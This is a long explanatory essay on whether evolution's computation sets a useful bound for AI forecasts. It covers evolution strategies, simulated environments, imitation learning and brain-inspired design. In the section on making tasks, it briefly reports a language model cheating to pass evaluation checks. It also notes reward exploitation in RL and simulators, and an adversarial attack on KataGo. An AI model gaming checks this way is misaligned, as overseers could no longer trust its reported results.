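Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reinforcement learning with a method that uses no backpropagation. They made 30 variants of a language model by adding random noise to every parameter, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each variant on problems from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They then shifted the original model's parameters by the average of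 the 30 noise patterns, each weighted by its variant's score. All methods had the same number of problem attempts for training.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

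Evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested, and in most cases needed less than 20% as many attempts to match it. The researchers also tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model, but used the same settings for evolution strategies on all of them. In another experiment, which rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while evolution strategies did not.

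This is surprising given the dimension argument. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, the sum of 30 random changes has a cosine of about 0.00007 with the gradient, so the model should hardly improve if all of its parameters matter. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be low intrinsic dimension, which means that a trained model needs to move in only a few independent directions to learn a new task. Learning would then be much easier than the number of parameters suggests, as in the example where only 100 of a million parameters matter.

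The result doesn't show that evolution strategies could replace backpropagation in general. Gradient training had already produced these models, and may be why random changes to them are so often useful. Reinforcement learning also had only the final reward to learn from, so the experiment did not compare evolution strategies with training on a smooth objective such as text prediction. Earlier work that used evolution strategies on networks with a few million parameters or fewer, mostly from scratch, needed populations of 10,000 or more. A forecaster who assumes that gradients save a factor equal to the number of parameters will probably overestimate the saving, but it could still be very large for a search that starts from a random network.

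## The richness of the natural environment

Gradient descent improves a network on the tasks it trains on, so a network that trains only on easy tasks soon has nothing left to learn. Natural selection did not run short of tasks, because animals lived in a physical world that nobody had to simulate, among other organisms that kept changing the problems they faced. Engineers have to build or simulate whatever their systems learn from, and the evolution anchor does not include the computation this takes.

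### Physics at no cost

When a fish turns, the water pushes back on its whole body, and what it sees and smells changes, all without a processor. To give a simulated fish the same experience, an engineer has to calculate the flow of the water, the light and the spread of every smell. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution had all of this "for free", and that simulating it down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation.

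Robots could learn in the real world instead, but only in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments with robots of visible size, even if the robots could survive and reproduce in the wild.

Real physics also has no bugs to exploit. Researchers who evolve virtual creatures have repeatedly found that the winners exploited errors in the simulator, for example by sinking slightly into the floor and gaining energy when the program pushed them out again.

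### Other organisms as a curriculum

The other advantage of the natural environment was that it kept getting harder. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the board game Go. Suppose one person places black stones on an empty board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing more to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the same board and stones make a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

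Leibo and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, call the shortage of good training tasks "the problem problem". Researchers were designing each new simulated world by hand, which is slow, and an agent can become only as clever as its worlds require. Life avoided this shortage because each species is part of the environment of others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

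An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that arises as organisms adapt to one another. Suppose a predator and its prey are well adapted to each other. If the prey evolves a better way of hiding, the predator's old method of hunting becomes less successful, so variants that hunt differently gain an advantage. When one of these variants spreads, the prey's hiding becomes less successful in turn. Each change in one species alters what works for the other, so neither has to seek out anything new. A population stuck on a local optimum can start evolving again because the fitness landscape has shifted.

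In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for using objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps. The hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. Later the seekers found a way to ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking every box in place. These strategies took hundreds of millions of rounds to develop, in a world with only a few kinds of object.

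An autocurriculum can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock favours paper, which favours scissors, which favours rock again. Leibo and colleagues note that populations with incentives like these often oscillate, so the same challenges return without leading to anything new. This can also happen in self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, if it forgets how to beat its older versions. Developers therefore usually train the program against a large and varied set of earlier versions as well as the latest one.

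In a game as complicated as Go, self-play has kept producing new strategies for a long time. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard sequences of moves known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of its own variations. But self-play can leave a program with weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. The attacker had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and had never learned to exploit when playing copies of itself, even though the attacker was not good at Go in general.

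Arms races in nature were not necessarily a curriculum for intelligence either, as the one between immune systems and parasites shows. Some researchers have proposed that human ancestors were in a cognitive arms race, needing ever more intelligence to manipulate others who were also becoming more intelligent. This would be an autocurriculum, but González-Forero and Gardner's model of brain growth gives the hypothesis little support.

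### Open-ended search

Some researchers go further and argue that AI systems will need an endless supply of new problems. In a 2024 position paper, Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind claimed that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if the observer's predictions, based on what has appeared so far, get worse the further ahead the observer predicts. It is learnable if those predictions improve as the observer sees more. Random static on a screen is not learnable because it never becomes predictable, while a fixed textbook is learnable but eventually contains nothing new.

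By this definition, a self-play program for Go can be open-ended within Go, but a model trained on a fixed collection of text is not, because the collection ends. The paper argues that open-endedness is necessary but does not test this, and its definition depends on the choice of observer. But it clearly describes what the natural environment may have provided, a stream of problems that organisms could still learn from after solving earlier ones.

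*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, comes close to a test on a small scale. One language model invented programming puzzles and solved them, such as working out the output of a short program from its input. The model received a larger reward for inventing puzzles it usually failed to solve, but none for those it never solved, so the puzzles tended to stay near the limit of its ability. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. The trained model outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

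The model in this experiment had already trained on a huge amount of human text, so the result does not show that a model can create all of its own training material. The puzzles were also all short programs with checkable answers, and a model could presumably become very good at such puzzles without learning how to negotiate or run a laboratory.

### What counting only neurons leaves out

If the environment contributed so much to the evolution of intelligence, an estimate of evolution's computation should perhaps include the computation needed to simulate the environment. Sempere raises this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. A simulation has to calculate what an animal senses in order to determine how its neurons would fire, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Sempere thinks that Cotra's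 estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude, but he does not claim to know how many.

The size of the error depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere's low example is the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. His high example is a planet with a complex atmosphere, which might be far beyond present supercomputers. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) estimated the computation needed to run two such examples for the length of evolutionary history. The hardware for one copy of Minecraft would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a computer that simulates the atmosphere would perform about 4 × 10^29. Even the larger number is about 250 billion times smaller than the anchor.

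That comparison greatly understates the computation the environment would need, since 10^21 worms could hardly all share one copy of a Minecraft-like world. It is more informative to compare the computation needed for one animal's world with that needed for its brain. The table gives every animal its own copy of a world as detailed as Minecraft. The fruit fly figure assumes 10^5 neurons at 1,000 FLOP per second each, the simplest neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

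| Learner | Computation of the learner, FLOP per second | Computation of the world compared with the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 50 million times as much |
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 5,000 times as much |
| Language model with 100 billion parameters, writing 50 words per second | about 10^13 | one twentieth |
| Human | 10^15 | one two-thousandth |

Simulating the environment adds almost nothing to the computation needed for an animal with a large brain, but it accounts for nearly all of it for a worm. Most of the animals counted in the evolution anchor are worms, so giving each worm its own simulated environment would raise the total from 10^41 to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

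Animals can share a simulated world, however. One commenter on Sempere's post divided the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres into plots of 10 by 10 metres and gave each plot 10^12 FLOP per second, about as much as a good graphics card. In total, the plots need 5 × 10^24 FLOP per second, half as much as the worms' neurons, which is a trivial correction to such a rough estimate. But each plot would contain about 200 million worms, leaving only 5,000 FLOP per second to calculate what each worm touches and smells. The correction therefore ranges from 50% to a factor of 50 million, depending on how realistic a worm's life has to be.

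Other commenters replied that the environment could be much simpler than the real world. Cotra had already argued in her report that the environment takes negligible computation when a model learns from text, code or images, and that very abstract mathematical environments might be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thought that a video game and the agent playing it used roughly similar amounts of computation, and that a larger agent could still improve in the same game. If a task needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of one model, which can be trained on every copy's experience.

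This is a good reply for someone who wants to train one large model, but it is weaker as a defence of the anchor. People find the anchor persuasive because evolution is known to have worked once, in the real world with all its complexity. Nobody has shown that 10^41 FLOP of evolution in a simple game would produce anything intelligent. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to estimate the least detailed world that would be enough, and gave up partly for this reason. A smaller world would need a smaller population, and their estimate would reflect what they imagined evolution could do rather than what it did.

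Dividing a simulation into neurons and environment also leaves out the rest of the body. Simple organisms regulate themselves and solve quite difficult problems with chemical signals spread across many cells, and an immune system learns to recognise new parasites without any neurons. A faithful simulation would have to include these processes, at least where they affect which animals survive.

### Counting every atom

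*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, takes this objection to its extreme. It argues that neural computation deserves special treatment within one lifetime, because learning changes the brain and the rest of the body only supports it. Over evolutionary time, however, the DNA changes, and neurons affect it only through their effect on fitness, as the heart, the gut and the weather do, so there is no reason to count only neurons.

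The essay therefore counts atoms, and assumes that each atom does the equivalent of one calculation per second. It allows 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. Over 10^16 seconds, it arrives at 10^70 FLOP. Its inputs actually multiply to much less:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt also get 10^60, and think the larger figure is probably a typing error. The whole Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so even simulating all of them at one calculation per atom per second would take only 10^66 calculations. But one calculation per second is far too few to simulate an atom. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so each atom needs at least 10^15 calculations per simulated second, which raises the 10^60 estimate to at least 10^75.

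According to the essay, AI developers will probably need far less than this, mainly because engineers can learn from existing human brains. The essay concludes only that evolution puts a much weaker limit on the computation needed for AI than the anchor suggests, and that forecasters should be less certain about when such AI will arrive. That conclusion is fair for anyone who had treated 10^41 as a strict maximum.

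The estimate is much less useful as a measure of what evolution did. Most atoms in an animal's surroundings affect its fitness only in bulk. A worm responds to the temperature of the soil, which a program can store as one number, and not to the motion of each molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt also describe an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that had nothing to do with evolution, he arrived at about 10^45 FLOP. This limits how much information processing could have happened on Earth, but a simulation could need more computation, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself.

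### How simple a training world can be

Shulman and Bostrom think that a world designed to reward reasoning would plausibly be more efficient for evolving intelligence than a close copy of nature, since much of nature's detail concerns things that a reasoning system could do without. In 2012 their only examples were programs that proved theorems or played in simple tournaments. AI developers have since tried several kinds of artificial world on a large scale.

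Text is the environment that takes the least computation to provide. The computer only has to read it from storage, which takes almost no computation compared with running the model, and text describes far more of the world than any simulator does. But text does not change in response to what a model does, so a model can read about a thousand experiments but cannot find out what would have happened if someone had changed one of them.

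Running a program also tests it, and if it crashes, the model can change a line and see what happens. This makes programming an unusually rich environment for the computation it uses, and the results of *Absolute Zero* and the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that systems can keep improving in it for some time without new problems from people. But in both cases the improvement is largely in programming and closely related skills, as one would expect if a system learns only what its environment requires.

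Games with opponents can become very difficult while taking very little computation to run, as Go shows. The difficulty is also confined to the game, and AlphaGo Zero learned only about Go.

Simulated computers are closer to everyday work. Developers start a virtual machine with an ordinary browser, files and office programs, give the model a task such as correcting a set of accounts, and run a script to check the result. The virtual machine needs much less computation than a large model. When a task involves a customer or a colleague, another language model can play that person, which at most roughly doubles the computation if the two models are the same size. For a large model, present practice supports Cotra's view that simulating the world takes less computation than running the learner, or about as much.

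Making the tasks still takes a lot of work. Somebody has to think of each one, supply realistic files and write a check that the model cannot pass by cheating, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing in its tests. This is what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Language models can now write many of the tasks, but those tasks include only the difficulties that a model comes up with. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves the evaluators, but this only partly solves the problem. In nature, predators got new problems from the prey that survived their last solution, and nobody had to check whether those problems were good ones.

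## Learning from human data instead of evolving from scratch

Developers need fewer simulated worlds because people have already written down much of what they learned from living in the real one. Earlier generations learned to boil river water by falling ill, for example, and a model can pick up that lesson by learning to predict written warnings to travellers. Natural selection also shaped the brains that produce human writing, so a model that predicts this writing starts from the results of two long searches, evolution and cultural history, without repeating either.

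Patel uses Arctic seal hunting as an example in *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The hunt involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could work out all of them by reasoning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that young hunters have to copy their elders first and can then make small improvements.

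### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he says a zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth. Evolution built that ability in, and Karpathy doesn't know how to repeat the process on a computer. But developers can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also builds in a lot of knowledge and some intelligence. Reinforcement learning can then start from that network. He compares the resulting systems to ghosts rather than animals, because they come from copying what people have put online.

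Patel objected that evolution supplies a learning algorithm, not knowledge. The human genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so each child has to grow a brain and then learn. A trained network's weights are more like a finished brain. Patel estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, or about 10^12 bits in total. That is some 175 times as much as the human genome can hold.

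Karpathy agreed with part of this. He thinks a network gains both knowledge and internal procedures for solving problems during pretraining. One such procedure is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. He suspects the knowledge is partly a hindrance, because models cope badly with situations unlike those on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core".

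The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with both of them in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He argues that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits, and he doubts that anyone can separate knowledge from intelligence so neatly. The zebra is a good example for his side.

Whether pretraining supplies only knowledge or also a way of learning matters for the evolution anchor. If it supplied only knowledge, it would replace what a person learns in a lifetime, and engineers would still have to find a learning algorithm some other way. In-context learning suggests that pretraining also replaces part of evolution's search for such an algorithm. It can't have replaced all of that search, since people designed the network and the training procedure.

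### Reinforcement learning in Minecraft with and without imitation

Karpathy's view comes partly from a failed project he worked on in OpenAI's early years, a program that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

Minecraft shows how severe this problem can be. A player who is already facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row, at 20 actions per second, to get one log. If a random player attacks half the time, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is:

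(1/2)^60 ≈ 1 in 10^18

Even if the tree were always in front of it, this player would need about 3.7 billion years on average to collect a log. A player that had learned from people to attack 95% of the time would succeed in about one try in 22.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tested how much imitation helps. Online videos of Minecraft don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a model that works out each action from the video frames before and after it, and it got 90.6% of key presses right. This model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, equal to eight years of continuous play. Finally, the researchers used the labelled video to train a second network to predict a player's next action from past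 frames alone.

The second network learned to chop down trees and build crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. It was useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which the researchers used to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. Each item on the way to the pickaxe earned a reward. Training lasted about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 22 years of play, from three different starting points.

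| Starting point | Total reward per episode | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | almost 0 | Occasional sticks, but never a reliable supply of logs |
| Network that had imitated 70,000 hours of video | about 13 | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| The same network after more imitation of early-game videos | about 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

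The network also needed to keep what it had learned by imitation, so the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. Without this penalty it stopped improving after 100,000 episodes, probably because it forgot later skills while still practising the early ones.

Baker and colleagues made exploration much harder by giving the network the same controls as a person, so the random network's failure doesn't prove that the task was impossible without human examples. In 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program DreamerV3 had collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, but with simpler controls and blocks that broke faster. Engineers can therefore replace some of the human data by making the environment easier, if they can control it.

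### DeepSeek-R1 and the value of a good starting model

The same order of training, imitation and then reinforcement learning, is behind recent models that reason at length before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. The researchers began with a language model that they had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it no human examples of reasoning beyond what its pretraining text contained. In each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers scored each attempt against the other 15:

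score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right attempts each score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 15.6% of the time on a question has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, whereas a model that is right once in a million times would succeed on about one group in 62,500. (These figures ignore a smaller point, that the model also earned a reward for using the right format.)

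Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. The model made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during this training. DeepSeek's researchers credit much of the gain to pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so part of the help may have come from other AI systems.

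This experiment had no control run from a random network, so it doesn't measure how much computation the pretraining saved. Results for smaller models give some idea of how much the starting point matters. According to DeepSeek, the same method failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to repeat the work, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi that reached 56.4% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone, so size was not the only obstacle. Xiaomi had chosen pretraining data with a lot of reasoning in it, which may explain the difference.

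A smaller model did better by imitating a strong one than by reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead to imitate about 800,000 samples from R1's training data.

### Why Go did not need human games

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case in which a program did better without human examples. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2017 that it began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned from human games before it played against itself. Silver's team also trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's on human games only. This network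 was stronger at first and better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch through self-play. Every game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so a beginner gets a useful signal from the first game. A program playing a copy of itself is also as likely to win as to lose, so each result gives one bit of information, the most a win or loss can give on average. An attempt with a one in a million chance of success gives about 0.00002 bits on average.

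AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating demonstrations that it produced through its own search. Before each move, it used its network to look ahead through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to guess that move immediately, which made the next search more effective. This method requires a simulator that can predict exactly what each move will do, and for Go that simulator can be a short program.

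Mathematics shares some of Go's advantages for learning without human data. Formal proofs are easy to check, but a random string of symbols almost never proves anything, and there is no equally strong opponent to provide the next problem. Running a company has none of these advantages, because nobody can simulate customers exactly and results may take years. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a search can do without human data when it has an exact simulator and frequent feedback, but weak evidence about general intelligence.

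### Sutton's case against starting from imitation

Sutton thinks human text is the wrong starting point for developers. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. Its predictions don't change the world, so it has no real goal and no way of finding out which action was right. In his view, pretraining can't provide useful initial beliefs because beliefs must be about some truth. Animals learn by trying things and observing the consequences. He adds that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, improved on AlphaGo by using experience instead of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to improve on language models in the same way.

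Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, and he described imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. The comparison is loose, since reinforcement learning only measures how well a learner's own choice worked, while pretraining provides the token that actually came next. But his main claim, that imitation can help a model learn from ground truth, fits the evidence. R1-Zero got ground truth in the form of correct answers, and the Minecraft network learned from the consequences of its actions. Both made progress because imitation had already made success likely enough to happen.

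Sutton has a partial answer. He treats mathematics as a special case because he thinks finding a proof is a kind of planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. Minecraft is closer to what he means, but it is still a game with eight years of video to copy, and many practical jobs have no similar recordings.

His strongest point for a forecaster may be about animals. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. If he is right, text conveys the top layer well and the rest badly, because people rarely write down how to keep their balance or recognise a face. Patel noticed in that interview that language models can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but can't keep learning throughout life, as all mammals do. Most of the evolution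 anchor's computation also took place in animals without language. However, we can't infer how hard an ability will be to engineer from the amount of computation evolution used on it.

Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is less dismissive than his arguments might suggest.

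### The supply of human data

Human text will also run out. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, give or take a factor of three. DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens are about 5% of that, so training on 20 times as much data would take nearly all of it. People will keep writing, but probably not fast enough to match training runs that grow several-fold each year.

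Models could generate their own training text, but Karpathy told Patel that training on it tends to make them worse. If a model is asked to reflect on a chapter ten times, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. Sutton calls using such synthetic data a big mistake.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. The comparison works only if the early data helps developers reach a source that doesn't run out. Reinforcement learning may be such a source for some subjects. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at only about 200,000 questions and produced all the reasoning itself. DeepSeek still relied on human examples for subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, and describes the lack of a reliable reward there as an open problem.

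### Whether an imitator can surpass its source

A perfect imitator would make people's mistakes as often as people do. If 70% of those who write about a problem get it right, a model that reproduced their answers in proportion would be right 70% of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right every time on this problem, but wrong whenever the most common answer was wrong. Taking the most common of several answers also raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. An imitator can therefore do better than the typical writer it learned from, and one that has read about every subject knows more than any one writer. But neither effect gives it an idea that nobody has had.

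DeepSeek's researchers think that imitation can also limit a model. People who write out a solution usually omit their false starts and checks, so a model that copies the solution gets little of the reasoning. An early version of R1, after training on a few thousand examples edited to read more naturally, scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, although the researchers attribute this to the small number of examples. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, but on a Chinese mathematics competition it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%.

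A search that starts from imitation can surpass what it imitated. The Minecraft network made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, while human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15%. People were still better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes compared with the network's 2.5%.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence. When Patel interviewed Sutton, he could point to language models that had reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had already solved those problems, so the models matched excellent humans without going beyond what people knew. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, went further by finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Language models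 proposed changes to computer programs, an automatic test scored them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the better ones. This was still mutation and selection, but the mutations came from models that had learned from human programmers, so a much larger share of them were sensible.

These systems are evidence against the idea that learning from human data limits a system to human-level performance. They don't show that imitation alone can produce discoveries, because they combined it with a test that did not depend on human opinion. The same combination should work in the parts of research where a computation or a quick experiment can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing which questions matter, because the only quick test is other researchers' opinions, which are the kind of human judgement that an imitator already copies.

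### Whether to count the borrowed search

Human text took an enormous amount of computation to produce. If each life up to age 32 takes 10^24 FLOP, the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived used at most about 10^35 FLOP. Cotra estimates that the evolutionary search that produced their brains took 10^41 FLOP. Whether a forecaster should count this computation depends on the question they are trying to answer.

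An estimate of the computation developers will need to build human-level AI should leave out the evolutionary search that led to human text. The text already exists, and developers can use it without repeating that search, just as researchers can use an idea from neuroscience without re-evolving the brain. This is one reason current models can be so capable with a tiny fraction of the computation estimated for evolution.

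A comparison of how efficiently engineers and natural selection search has to include the computation that went into producing human data, or it gives engineers credit for evolution's work. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model illustrates this on a small scale. It did much better by imitation than by reinforcement learning, but only because DeepSeek had already used a much larger model, R1, to find the reasoning it copied. A company that wants a second model like it can ignore the computation used to train R1, but a researcher comparing imitation with reinforcement learning as ways to discover good reasoning has to include it.

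Adding the whole anchor to every model's training computation would overcorrect, because any system that learned from people would then need more computation than evolution by definition. A fair comparison requires a system that learns without human data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, but nobody has built a generally intelligent system this way, so the efficiency of engineered search for general intelligence remains mostly untested.

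Learning from human data also saves less computation for abilities that people don't have. A system can learn much of what it needs to reach human level from that data, but above that level it has to find new results itself, which requires computation and tests.

A forecaster can also count the same saving twice. Suppose that training on human text gives a model an ability that natural selection took 10^38 FLOP to produce. The model avoids all of that computation, including whatever part was due to weak selection, slow generations or poor feedback. Reducing the 10^38 for each of those handicaps and then again for human data would make the discount too large.

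## Human insight and lessons from the brain in AI design

Human data can teach a network a lot, but someone still has to find a network and a training method that can learn from it. AI researchers do much of this outer-loop search by reasoning. Mutations occur whether or not they are likely to help, but researchers usually have a reason to expect a change to work, so they can rule out most alternatives without testing them.

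To train a recurrent network on a text, a program passes an error signal back through every word. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.8, then after 50 steps it is about 70,000 times weaker, and the network learns almost nothing from the early words. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for a memory cell that multiplies the signal by 1. Random changes to a network might eventually have produced such a cell, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew from the analysis what to look for.

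Researchers can also study brains and copy solutions that natural selection has already found.

### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats simple patterns. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at one angle anywhere within a small area. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

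The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in 1980 for the neocognitron, a network that recognised handwritten characters. Its layers alternated between units that detected a feature at one position and units that responded if any of several neighbouring detectors did. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from US mail. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 different weights, because detectors for the same feature shared their weights. Such networks became known as convolutional networks.

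Sharing weights greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels and a layer has one unit per pixel. If every unit connects to every pixel, the network has to learn 100 million weights. If every unit looks at a 5 × 5 patch and all units share the same weights, it has to learn 25. Real networks use many sets of shared weights per layer, but the total is still tiny by comparison.

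Only part of this design came from the brain. The local detectors and alternating layers follow Hubel and Wiesel, but neurons in different parts of the cortex have no obvious way to share identical connections, and LeCun's training method did not come from experiments on cats. An engineer could also have reasoned that a digit looks the same wherever it appears in an image. We therefore can't say how many failed designs the neuroscience helped engineers avoid.

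### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Another borrowing began with psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, meaning the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that change from moment to moment, and Sutton published the general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. In its simplest form:

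error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

The value of a situation is the reward that the learner expects from then on. After each error, the learner moves the value of the previous situation a little in the direction of the error. Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and is followed by juice worth 1:

| Case | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
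|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 | −1 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. At first the neurons fired when the monkeys received juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine carries the same kind of error signal used in temporal-difference learning, an AI method for learning to predict reward.

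An idea later moved from AI to neuroscience again. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved reinforcement learning by having a program learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only their average. In 2020 a group from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs of the same method in mice, whose dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they signaled that it was better than expected.

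Not all neuroscientists accept this account of dopamine, and people who know an algorithm well may be inclined to see it in their data. But if the account is roughly right, researchers worked out one of evolution's learning rules by studying animal behavior, before anyone had found it in a brain.

### The transformer and the Bitter Lesson

The transformer, the design behind current language models, owes little to the brain. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 for translation. They wanted to make fuller use of parallel chips, because recurrent networks process text word by word and leave much of such a chip idle.

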